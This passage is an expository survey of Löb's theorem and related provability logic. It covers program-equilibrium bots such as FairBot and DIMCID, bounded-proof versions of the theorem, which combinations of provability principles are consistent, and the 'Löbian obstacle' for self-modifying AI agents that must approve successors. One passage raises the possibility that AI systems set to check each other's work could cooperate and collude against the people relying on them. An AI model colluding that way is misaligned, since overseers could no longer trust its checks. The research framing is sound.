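The main difficulty was that the second theorem requires reasoning inside a formal system itself defined inside Lean. The formalization avoided most of this reasoning by using the completeness theorem of first-order logic, which states that a system proves every sentence true in all its models. It was therefore enough to show that a sentence is true in every model, without writing out a formal derivation. Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so the main benefit is probably a library that other researchers can build on.

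### Two programs that cooperate

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does.

Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One possible program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, but adding a comment to one makes both defect. FairBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one.

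It seems that two FairBots should defect against each other, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved in 2014 that two FairBots cooperate with each other, and Levine presents their result. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a PA-proof of φ exists, each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and φ is true. This argument uses only the source code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out and proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

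If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The opponent can be a differently written program, since FairBot's choice depends on what the opponent does, not on how it is written. Because FairBot's action depends only on what PA proves, the outcomes of many matches between such programs can be computed using the finite trees of GL.

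### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, the same kind of reasoning leads to a bad choice. An agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and its payoff is the amount it takes. It searches for T-proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes five, it gets x, and if it takes ten, it gets y". It takes five if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes ten.

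Let φ be "if the agent takes five, it gets 5, and if it takes ten, it gets 0". Suppose T proves φ. Then the agent finds a proof that five is the better choice and takes five. The first half of φ is true because taking five pays 5. The second half is true because the agent does not take ten, and an implication with a false antecedent is true. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ. The agent therefore finds a proof and takes the five dollars.

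The proof is valid, and φ is true. The fault is in the agent's design, because the agent treats "if the agent takes ten, it gets 0" as a prediction of what would happen if it took ten. A material implication with a false antecedent does not support that prediction.

One repair is to have the agent first search for a proof that it will not take ten, and take ten if it finds one. T proves that taking ten pays 10. This and φ together imply that the agent does not take ten. If T proved φ, the agent would find a proof of that conclusion and take ten, which would make a theorem of T false. So if T is sound, T does not prove φ, and the agent takes the ten dollars. The repair prevents this mistake but does not explain how an agent should reason about actions it will not take.

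### Self-fulfilling statements

FairBot and the five-and-ten agent both act in a certain way if they find a proof of some statement φ, and acting that way makes φ true. This is provable in T from the source code, so T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ, so the proof that the program searches for exists whether or not φ is desirable.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) found another harmful case in a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent once its limit on proof length is high enough. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is also provable, again because its first part is false, so DIMCID finds a proof and defects.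 This makes "DIMCID defects" self-fulfilling. The result contradicts a claim by earlier researchers, which had seemed reasonable, that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

Even FairBot's cooperation can be undesirable. Some safety methods have AI systems check each other's work, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that if such systems cooperate, they could be colluding against the people relying on them.

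### Provers with limited budgets

FairBot and the five-and-ten agent, as described so far, search for proofs without limit. If no proof exists, the search never ends and the program never acts, so a real program has to stop searching at some point.

Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a T-proof of at most k symbols. For any particular k, T proves □ₖφ → φ for every φ, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Either one of them proves φ, or T can show by calculation that none does. Löb's theorem may still matter for real programs, because a proof that checks every possible proof of up to k symbols has length exponential in k, so a program that can search only up to k symbols could not find it.

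Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of these lengths. It concerns a claim p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two FairBots with search limit k cooperate". Suppose T proves that for all k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. The theorem concludes that for some threshold, T proves p(k) for every k above it. Critch makes the following assumptions:

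- T can express every computable function.
- T can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- T allows abbreviations, so a long expression has to appear in full only once.
- There is a function ℰ such that T can prove "φ has a proof of at most k symbols" in at most ℰ(k) symbols whenever it is true, and T can prove this general fact.
- f(k) grows faster than ℰ(c·log k) for every constant c.

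Logarithms appear because an argument that covers all k has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes 333 binary digits for k = 10¹⁰⁰. Critch expected ℰ to grow only in proportion to k in well-designed systems. The proofs in the argument are then about log k symbols long, while a FairBot with limit k searches through proofs of up to k symbols. For large enough k, the proofs fit well within that limit, so two FairBots cooperate.

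### The gap in the bounded theorem

The published proof had a gap. According to Levine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found it while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026. Levine calls the condition the theorem requires "internal domination", which most likely means that T itself must prove that f eventually exceeds the other lengths in the argument. Critch's 2016 proof uses inequalities of this kind inside T, but its stated assumptions guarantee only that they are true, not that T proves them.

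An example shows why some condition of this sort is necessary. Let p(k) be "no number up to k codes a T-proof of 0 = 1". Let f(k) be k if p(k) is true, and 0 if it is false. If T is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so f grows fast enough. T also proves that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. This is because a false p(k) would make f(k) equal 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. The theorem as stated in 2016 would then imply that T proves p(k) for all large k, and so proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem. The example violates the new condition because T cannot prove that f keeps growing.

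FairBot does not have this problem, because its f(k) is k, and T can prove that k eventually exceeds any multiple of log k. But someone still has to establish the other length bounds for an actual formal system.

Duclaux and colleagues did this in Lean, using Saitou and Noguchi's library. Their system is PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" and an axiom about them. They prove that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for ℰ, rather than assuming that ℰ is linear. This step is the bounded counterpart of provability of provability, and it accounts for about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of code. AI agents wrote most of the code, but Lean checked every proof. Readers still have to trust Lean, the library, and ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean. The project confirms that two FairBots with limit k cooperate for every sufficiently large k.

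Nobody knows how large k has to be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. The proved bound is of little practical use. Even if all its constants were 1 and the argument applied it only to proofs of log₂ k symbols, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would exceed k until k reached about 3 × 10³². No computer could search all proofs up to that length. The true threshold may be far lower, because the bound covers the worst case and a program could look for likely proofs first.

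### When a search fails

Another difficulty arises for bounded programs when a proof depends on some other search having failed. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As with the earlier program that no sound gatekeeper could clear, finding the proof would make the proved statement false, so the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects against its copy" is then true but has no proof within the limit. T can prove it with a longer proof, so proving that a search has failed can take more symbols than the search allows.

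This can affect FairBot. Suppose FairBot searches proofs of up to k symbols, and its opponent cooperates unless it finds, with the same limit, a proof that FairBot is a certain third program. The opponent's search fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that this search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would give T a proof, about k symbols long, that T has no proof of a contradiction in about k symbols. A proof of this kind needs at least kᵋ symbols for some ε greater than 0, but to their knowledge it is an open question whether about k symbols are enough. If FairBot has no proof within its limit, it defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

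## Which principles a provability predicate can satisfy together

The standard provability predicate satisfies necessitation, distribution and provability of provability, but by Löb's theorem it satisfies reflection, □φ → φ, only where T already proves φ. Another formula might do better, so logicians have asked which combinations of these principles a single formula can satisfy.

Here, □ is any formula with one free variable, and T is any formal system in which the diagonal lemma holds. The formula could express provability, truth, necessity, knowledge or belief. A selection of principles is contradictory if every T that satisfies it is inconsistent.

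### Necessitation and reflection

The American logician Richard Montague proved in 1963 that necessitation and reflection are contradictory together.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | δ ↔ ¬□δ | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □δ → δ | Reflection |
| 3 | □δ → ¬□δ | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬□δ | Line 3 |
| 5 | δ | Lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | □δ | Necessitation, line 5 |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The proof uses reflection for only one sentence, and it uses neither distribution nor provability of provability, so giving up those two principles does not avoid the contradiction. Löb's theorem already gives the same result for predicates that satisfy the derivability conditions, but Montague's theorem also covers predicates that do not.

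Each principle is consistent on its own. The formula x = x satisfies necessitation because it holds of every sentence, and x ≠ x satisfies reflection because it holds of none.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Montague developed a modal logic in which necessity is a predicate of sentences, and showed that it leads to paradoxes like those about truth.

### Truth, knowledge and belief

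The best-known of those paradoxes is the liar, the sentence "this sentence is not true". Following the logician Alfred Tarski, *Development Processes* (2025) formalizes it as the inconsistency of PA with the principle True(φ) ↔ φ for every φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ equivalent to ¬True(λ), and the principle also makes λ equivalent to True(λ). Tarski concluded in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

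Montague's theorem is stronger than Tarski's because it assumes necessitation in place of the principle φ → True(φ), which implies it. If T proves φ, the principle lets T prove True(φ) as well. The converse fails for provability, where T satisfies necessitation but often cannot prove φ → □φ.

David Kaplan and Montague had published a related paradox about knowledge in 1960. It came out of a puzzle about a teacher who announces an examination on a day that the pupils cannot know in advance. Let Kφ mean "the agent knows φ", and assume the following for every φ:

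- Whatever the agent knows is true, so Kφ → φ.
- The agent knows this, so K(Kφ → φ).
- The agent knows whatever follows, by logic and arithmetic, from what it knows.

Let κ be a sentence equivalent to ¬Kκ. By the reasoning in lines 1 to 5 above, Kκ → κ implies both κ and ¬Kκ. The agent knows Kκ → κ, so it knows κ, which contradicts ¬Kκ. This argument only requires the agent to know that its knowledge is reliable and to draw the consequences. The agent does not have to know every theorem of T.

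Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief cannot include Bφ → φ, where Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a similar problem arises if an ideal agent merely believes Bφ → φ for every φ, which means that it considers itself reliable. Suppose the agent also believes all logical truths and all consequences of its beliefs, and whenever it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. If it accepts even a few basic axioms of arithmetic, it believes everything.

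For some sentence δ, the believer concludes δ ↔ ¬Bδ from the axioms. It also believes Bδ → δ, so by lines 1 to 5 it comes to believe both δ and ¬Bδ. Because it believes δ, it also believes Bδ, which contradicts ¬Bδ. The believer's confidence in its own reliability is therefore enough to make its beliefs inconsistent, whether or not its other beliefs are true.

### Internal consistency

The internal consistency principle, ¬□⊥, is reflection for the single sentence ⊥. It is much weaker than full reflection, so deriving a contradiction from it requires more principles. Necessitation, distribution and provability of provability are enough, as Löb's theorem implies. There is also a short direct proof using Gödel's sentence G.

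| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G ↔ ¬□G | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □G → □¬□G | Necessitation and distribution, line 1 |
| 3 | □G → □□G | Provability of provability |
| 4 | □G → □⊥ | Necessitation and distribution, lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬□⊥ | Internal consistency |
| 6 | ¬□G | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | G | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □G | Necessitation, line 7 |

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. In Montague's proof, reflection leads almost immediately to ¬□δ. Here the assumption is weaker, so reaching ¬□G takes lines 2 to 4.

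A predicate can satisfy any three of the four principles without contradiction. The standard predicate satisfies all but internal consistency. The formula x ≠ x fails necessitation and trivially satisfies the other three. Less obvious formulas fail only distribution or only provability of provability.

### McGee's theorem

Suppose we give up provability of provability but add a generalisation principle: if □φ(n) holds for every number n, then □ also holds of the sentence "φ(n) for every n". This principle is natural for truth, since a general statement is true if all its instances are. Vann McGee proved in 1985 that a theory with this principle, necessitation, distribution and consistency is ω-inconsistent. Consistency here means □¬φ → ¬□φ, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥ given necessitation and distribution.

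A theory is ω-inconsistent if, for some property P, it proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but also proves that some number lacks P. An example uses the earlier program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and outputs 7 if it finds one. If PA is consistent, we can add the false axiom "this program outputs 7 at some point" to PA without creating a contradiction. The new theory proves, for each individual number, that the program does not output 7 when it reaches that number, but it also proves that the program outputs 7 at some number.

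This differs from a plain contradiction because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the instances, so it cannot combine them all to conclude that every number has P. The ω-rule would allow that conclusion, since it derives a general statement from its infinitely many instances, but no machine can apply a rule with infinitely many premises. An ω-inconsistent theory cannot be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but only of non-standard models, which contain additional "numbers" larger than all of these.

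Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short version of McGee's proof. Let □ⁿφ stand for φ preceded by n boxes, and let Ωφ mean that □ⁿφ holds for every n from 1 upwards. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ equivalent to ¬Ωγ. If □ expresses truth, γ states that adding "it is true that" to γ some number of times produces a falsehood. T can now reason by cases:

- Suppose □γ. By necessitation and distribution, □¬Ωγ follows, and by consistency so does ¬□Ωγ. But Ωγ implies □Ωγ, because if □ⁿγ holds for every n, so does □□ⁿγ, and the generalisation principle moves the outer box to the front. Therefore ¬Ωγ.
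- Suppose ¬□γ. Then ¬Ωγ, because Ωγ includes □γ.

T therefore proves ¬Ωγ, and hence γ. By repeated necessitation, T proves □ⁿγ for each n, but it also proves that □ⁿγ does not hold for every n.

Stern also derives the result from Löb's theorem. With the ω-rule, Ω satisfies all three derivability conditions, even if □ does not satisfy provability of provability. Löb's theorem then applies to Ω and, together with the consistency principle, yields a contradiction.

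The best-known theory affected by McGee's theorem is the theory of truth that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987. Its notion of truth is compositional, meaning that it follows the structure of sentences. For example, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are. The theory does not include True(φ) ↔ φ, but it proves φ if and only if it proves True(φ). *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) describes ω-inconsistency as a serious drawback of this symmetry. Dropping the rule that leads from True(φ) back to φ would not remove the ω-inconsistency. *A Friedman–Sheard-style Theory for Classical Realisability* (2025) notes that a compositional theory of truth is already ω-inconsistent with only necessitation, the rule that leads from φ to True(φ).

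However, if induction does not apply to formulas that contain the truth predicate, PA already proves every arithmetical sentence that the Friedman–Sheard theory over PA proves, so the theory's claims about programs are exactly as reliable as PA's. *Development Processes* also shows that the theory can be interpreted over the ordinary natural numbers if the set of sentences counted as true can change in stages.

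The generalisation principle is less plausible for provability than for truth, and the standard predicate violates it. For every number n, a consistent T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1, but T does not prove that no number codes such a proof.

### Restricting necessitation

We can keep reflection if we apply necessitation to fewer sentences. For example, let □φ mean "PA proves φ", and let T be PA with □φ → φ added as an axiom for every φ. If PA is sound, so is T. The theory T satisfies reflection, distribution and provability of provability, and it proves ¬□⊥. Montague's proof fails at line 6 because proving δ requires the new axioms. PA does not prove δ, so □δ is false.

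The drawback is that □ no longer describes provability in T. The theory can prove every instance of "if PA proves φ, then φ", but not every instance of "if T proves φ, then φ".

In 1960, John Myhill restricted necessitation by the form of the sentence, applying it only to purely arithmetical sentences. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) restricts it by the origin of the sentence. The paper proves that a weakened version of the modal logic S4, with □ as a predicate, is consistent with arithmetic, and presents a paradox that affects Myhill's restriction but not its own.

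### Predicates whose consistency T can prove

The simplest way to make T prove ¬□⊥ is to define □ so that it excludes 0 = 1. Andrzej Mostowski's predicate does this by counting a proof of φ only if it is not a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, no such proofs exist, so the predicate holds of exactly the theorems of T. In *A note on derivability conditions*, Kurahashi (2019) shows that Mostowski's predicate does not satisfy distribution but does satisfy a principle stronger than provability of provability.

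Mostowski's predicate also shows why distribution matters. T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense, but it can't prove the same about 0 = 2. This couldn't happen with a predicate that satisfies distribution, because the two sentences imply each other in T.

J. Barkley Rosser introduced a subtler predicate in 1936. A number y counts as a Rosser proof of φ if y codes a proof of φ and no number up to y codes a proof of ¬φ. Let □ᴿφ mean that φ has a Rosser proof. Again, if T is consistent, exactly the theorems of T have Rosser proofs.

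T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ by a finite check. Some number m codes a proof in T of ¬(0 = 1), and T proves by calculation that no number up to m codes a proof of 0 = 1. A larger number cannot code a Rosser proof of 0 = 1, because the smaller number m codes a proof of its negation. The same argument works for any sentence that T refutes.

Rosser used this predicate to improve Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Let R be equivalent to ¬□ᴿR. If T proved R, it would prove □ᴿR by necessitation and ¬□ᴿR by the equivalence. If T refuted R, it would prove ¬□ᴿR by the argument just given, and therefore R. A consistent T neither proves nor refutes R, so Rosser did not have to assume that T is sound.

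The eight-line proof above shows that every Rosser predicate lacks at least one of distribution and provability of provability. The order in which the proofs appear determines which. As Kurahashi recounts in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018), results by David Guaspari and Robert Solovay imply that some Rosser predicates lack both, while Toshiyasu Arai constructed one that satisfies distribution and another that satisfies provability of provability.

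Kurahashi constructed a Rosser predicate for which the general laws are exactly those that follow from necessitation, distribution and ¬□⊥. The construction lists the theorems of T in their usual order as long as no inconsistency appears. If one appeared, the construction would switch to a second procedure, which outputs every formula in an order chosen to preserve distribution. T is consistent, so the switch never happens and the list contains only theorems of T. But T cannot prove that the switch never happens, so what T can prove about the predicate also depends on the second procedure.

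Solomon Feferman had obtained a similar result in 1960 by, in effect, counting an axiom only if the axioms up to that point are consistent. PA can prove that any particular finite set of its own axioms is consistent, so for each individual axiom, it can prove that the axiom counts. It can also prove that the axioms that count are consistent together. However, no general procedure can decide whether a set of axioms is consistent, so a machine can no longer check a proof in this sense just by reading it.

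Each choice weakens the system's reasoning about its own theorems. Without distribution, the system cannot always derive "ψ is provable" from "φ is provable" and "φ → ψ is provable". For some Rosser predicates, T cannot rule out that a sentence and its negation both have Rosser proofs. This is possible because the test for ¬φ checks for earlier proofs of ¬¬φ rather than φ. Without provability of provability, distribution can still hold, but the system cannot always derive "it is provable that φ is provable" from "φ is provable".

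### Weaker conditions

Distribution combines two simpler conditions. The first, monotonicity, is that if T proves φ → ψ, it also proves □φ → □ψ. The second, called C, is □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ ∧ ψ), which means that if two sentences are provable, so is their conjunction.

Kurahashi's *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that monotonicity can be weakened to condition E: if T proves φ ↔ ψ, then T proves □φ ↔ □ψ. In the eight-line proof, E gives line 2 because G and ¬□G are equivalent. Condition C then combines □G and ¬□G inside one box, and E replaces their conjunction with ⊥.

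These conditions are weaker than distribution. Kurahashi constructs a predicate that satisfies E, C and provability of provability but excludes an unprovable sentence ξ by definition, so T proves ¬□ξ. If the predicate also satisfied distribution, T would prove □⊥ → □ξ, since a contradiction implies everything. T would then prove ¬□⊥, which the theorem rules out.

None of the three conditions can be dropped, because for any two of them, some predicate satisfies both and lets T prove ¬□⊥. Mostowski's predicate, for instance, satisfies C and provability of provability but not E. Given distribution, Löb's theorem still holds if provability of provability is weakened so that □φ implies only □□□φ, or so that □□φ implies □□□φ.

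Whether T can prove its own consistency also depends on how consistency is stated. With Mostowski's predicate, T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable (¬□⊥), but for some φ it cannot prove □φ → ¬□¬φ. Kurahashi therefore describes Gödel's second theorem as a collection of theorems, each with its own conditions. It remains open whether T could prove ¬□⊥ if the predicate satisfies monotonicity and T proves σ → □σ for every σ stating that a search succeeds. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) continues related work.

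In their Lean library, Saitou and Noguchi also treat the conditions separately, so that each theorem applies to any predicate with the required properties. For example, the proof that T does not refute G assumes only that T is consistent and proves φ whenever it proves □φ, so T need not be sound.

The table lists the main selections for theories with the diagonal lemma.

| Principles | Outcome | Source or example |
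|---|---|---|
| φ ↔ □φ for every φ | Contradiction | Tarski |
| Necessitation, reflection | Contradiction | Montague |
| Necessitation, distribution, provability of provability, ¬□⊥ | Contradiction | Gödel and Löb |
| Necessitation, E, C, provability of provability, ¬□⊥ | Contradiction | Kurahashi |
| Necessitation, distribution, ¬□⊥, generalisation | ω-inconsistency | McGee |
| Necessitation, distribution, provability of provability | Consistent | Standard predicate |
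| Necessitation, distribution, ¬□⊥ | Consistent | Some Rosser predicates, Feferman's predicate |
| Necessitation, provability of provability, ¬□⊥ | Consistent | Mostowski's predicate, some Rosser predicates |
| Reflection, distribution, provability of provability, ¬□⊥ | Consistent | "PA proves φ", in a stronger theory |

### Weaker arithmetic

We can also keep the ordinary notion of proof and weaken the arithmetic in T, but we have to weaken it surprisingly far. Even Robinson's arithmetic, Q, which has no induction and cannot prove that x + y = y + x, cannot prove its own consistency. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* (Visser, 2026) compares two very different proofs of this fact.

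Pavel Pudlák showed that if a machine can list the axioms of a consistent theory, the theory cannot contain Q together with a statement of its own consistency, even in translated form. In 1976, Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved a result about PA⁻, which has the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order but no induction. They showed that PA⁻ cannot prove the consistency of a theory with only two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. That theory's only axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its only rule is modus ponens. It never proves ⊥, because the first ⊥ in a proof would have to come from an earlier one. But this argument uses induction, which PA⁻ lacks. Some non-standard models of PA⁻ contain a "proof" of infinite length in which every ⊥ comes from an earlier ⊥, so there is no first one.

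Starting in 1993, Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency. Their basic operations include subtraction and division, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Pudlák's result does not apply to them because Q assumes that every two numbers have a product. Without that assumption, the usual arguments about a theory's own proofs do not work inside the theory.

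We can add true statements such as "this program never outputs 7" to Willard's theories as axioms, and the result still proves its own consistency. However, these theories cannot prove that multiplication always gives a result, so they cannot prove that an ordinary multiplication program always finishes. That makes them a poor basis for verifying software. For some of these theories, the consistency statement also covers only a restricted style of proof.

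### Operators instead of predicates

Modal logic avoids Montague's theorem by treating □ as an operator, like "not". The formula □p contains p itself instead of a code number for p, so the diagonal lemma does not apply. A modal logic can therefore have both necessitation and reflection without contradiction. If we erase every □ from a proof in such a logic, the axioms become ordinary logical truths and the rules still derive only logical truths from them, so the logic cannot prove ⊥.

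According to Parent's *A new modal liar* (2016), Montague's argument is the main reason most logicians now treat necessity as an operator. An operator is less expressive than a predicate. A single sentence using a predicate can state that everything a certain verifier accepts is true, whereas the operator alone gives only a separate formula □p → p for each p. A verifier also receives sentences as strings of symbols, and a predicate of code numbers describes this directly.

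The protection may also disappear once we add self-reference to a modal logic. The computer scientist Donald Perlis showed in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that modal logics are no safer from paradox than theories with predicates if both have the same means of self-reference. Parent argues that a paradox similar to the liar arises for operators even without necessitation, and cites Walter Dean's objection that Montague's use of necessitation is contentious. The lack of self-reference therefore protects an ordinary modal logic, but a system that reasons about its own code does not have that protection.

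### Whether a Rosser predicate expresses provability

Georg Kreisel gave a reason to dismiss Rosser predicates as a trick. In his view, a formula can hardly express "x is a theorem" in a theory that cannot prove such simple properties of theorems as the derivability conditions. On this view, the conditions are part of what "provable" means, so the "consistency" sentence that T proves using a Rosser predicate does not state that T is consistent.

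Kreisel held a different view in 1953, two years before Löb's paper. He replied to Henkin's question that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability, and he constructed formulas that gave different answers. Visser speculates that Löb's success led Kreisel to make conditions like Löb's a requirement.

Visser rejects the requirement because an arithmetical formula gets its meaning from the natural numbers, so it need not mean something different in each theory. Mathematicians who ask whether a theorem can be proved without a certain axiom assume that the theorem means the same with and without that axiom. The derivability conditions also fail to pick out provability, because the formula x = x satisfies them all.

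Visser's argument concerns weak theories such as Q, but it applies to Rosser predicates too. For a consistent T, the Rosser predicate and the standard one hold of the same sentences, so it seems too strong to say that the Rosser predicate has nothing to do with provability. Even so, T's proof of ¬□ᴿ⊥ is no evidence that T is consistent. The proof only covers the numbers up to m, and it would still be valid if a larger number coded a proof of 0 = 1.

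## Proving that a successor system is safe

An AI system that improves itself has to decide whether to hand its work over to a new version. If it acts only on proofs, it must first prove that the new version, which may also act only on proofs, will act well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another in turn.

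### Where the proof breaks down

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant. For each action a, let Safe(a) be the sentence "if the controller takes action a, no tank bursts". The agent takes action a only after it finds a proof of Safe(a) in T, and otherwise does nothing. It considers handing the plant over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same T, but searches for proofs a thousand times faster.

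1. The agent reads the successor's source code and proves in T that the successor takes an action only if a T-proof of its safety exists. In symbols, T ⊢ Takes(a) → □Safe(a) for every available action a.
2. The agent needs to prove that these actions really are safe, so that T ⊢ Takes(a) → Safe(a) for every a.
3. It does not know which proofs the successor will find. To get from step 1 to step 2 without knowing, it needs reflection, T ⊢ □Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every a.
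4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions that it already proves safe.
5. If some available action would burst a tank, a sound T does not prove that action safe. T therefore does not prove the implication for it, and the agent cannot complete step 3.

This is the Löbian obstacle. If the successor takes every action that T proves safe, the agent cannot avoid the obstacle by proving separately in T that the successor never takes the dangerous action. As with the earlier controller that opened valves based on proofs in PA, such a proof would let T prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent.

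*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) reaches the same result for an agent that compares expected utilities. The agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests better actions. It follows a suggestion only if a valid T-proof shows that the action is at least as good as the fallback. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, but the agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor of its own design. If T proved the reflection principle that the argument needs, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies.

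In this model, keeping the current code is one choice of successor, so the agent cannot use this argument to justify leaving itself unchanged either.

### What the agent can still approve

The obstacle applies when the agent has to approve proofs in advance, before anyone has found them. It leaves several kinds of successor available.

- The successor can submit each proof before it acts. The agent checks the proof and so proves Safe(a) itself. Checking is usually much faster than searching, so a slow agent can still benefit from a faster one, but it has to stay and check every action.
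- The successor can reason in a weaker theory. Standard set theory proves that PA's theorems are true, so an agent that reasons in set theory can approve a successor that reasons in PA.
- The successor can have a fixed safeguard. If its code refuses to open a valve above a certain pressure, the agent can prove this from the code, whatever T proves about valves.
- The successor can accept only proofs of up to k symbols. T proves reflection for these, but the obvious way to do so is to check all of them, which is the work the agent wanted to delegate.

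The agent cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons as strongly as it does and whose actions it cannot foresee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to pursue the agent's goals without predicting exactly what that self will do. This trust is important for self-improvement because an agent would have little reason to build a successor whose every action it could predict.

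### Theories that get weaker

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can then approve a successor that reasons in T₆. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, where the argument no longer works.

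Starting at a higher level allows more successors, but the sequence still ends. An agent at the first infinite level, above T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, has to choose a finite level for its successor, such as level 1,000,000, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before. Higher infinite levels don't avoid this, because mathematicians label them with ordinal numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

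Each step down also leaves the successor able to prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which keeps growing new ones. A player who chooses heads by any computable rule eventually wins. PA can prove this for any particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. PA with added reflection for PA can prove it for all heights. An agent that passed from the stronger theory to PA could no longer prove that a program playing this game always finishes.

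### Deferring trust without end

Another idea is an infinite chain of theories in which T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, T₁ proves that T₂ is sound, and so on. No theory has to prove its own soundness, and the number of successors is not limited.

The most direct version is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so T₀ can prove that raising every index by one in a proof of a contradiction in T₀ would give a proof of a contradiction in T₁. T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, so it proves its own consistency.

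Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by adding a condition to the axioms. Tₙ states that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is sound. If set theory is consistent, no number codes such a proof, so the condition always holds. The argument about raising indices requires a proof that the condition holds for all n. When the theories extend PA, they can check the condition for each n by calculation, but they cannot prove it for all n. The repaired theories are consistent. However, T₀ can prove that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and hence that set theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in this chain are consistent but unsound.

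In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an endless chain extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of the theories have only non-standard models. This means that none of them is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

### The procrastination paradox

To see why, suppose there is one agent for each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Agent n reasons in Tₙ, and it presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will.

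1. T₀ proves from this rule that agent 1 either presses the button or leaves it because T₁ proves that a later agent will press it.
2. T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, so in the second case a later agent really will press it.
3. In both cases, some agent after agent 0 presses the button. T₀ has now proved this, so agent 0 leaves the button alone.
4. The same argument works for agent 1, agent 2 and every other agent, so nobody ever presses the button.

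Each theory proves that a later agent will press the button, and each of these theorems is false. They can be true in a non-standard model, where the button can be pressed at a time step larger than every ordinary number.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a single agent that makes the same mistake by always leaving the button for its future self to press. They stress that the informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, not formal proofs. Researchers designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it turned out to have almost the same problem.

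If the agent reasons in ordinary set theory at every step, the argument fails at step 2. The agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. The obstacle that prevents it from approving good successors also prevents it from approving this bad plan, so a solution must let it approve good successors without letting it approve the plan.

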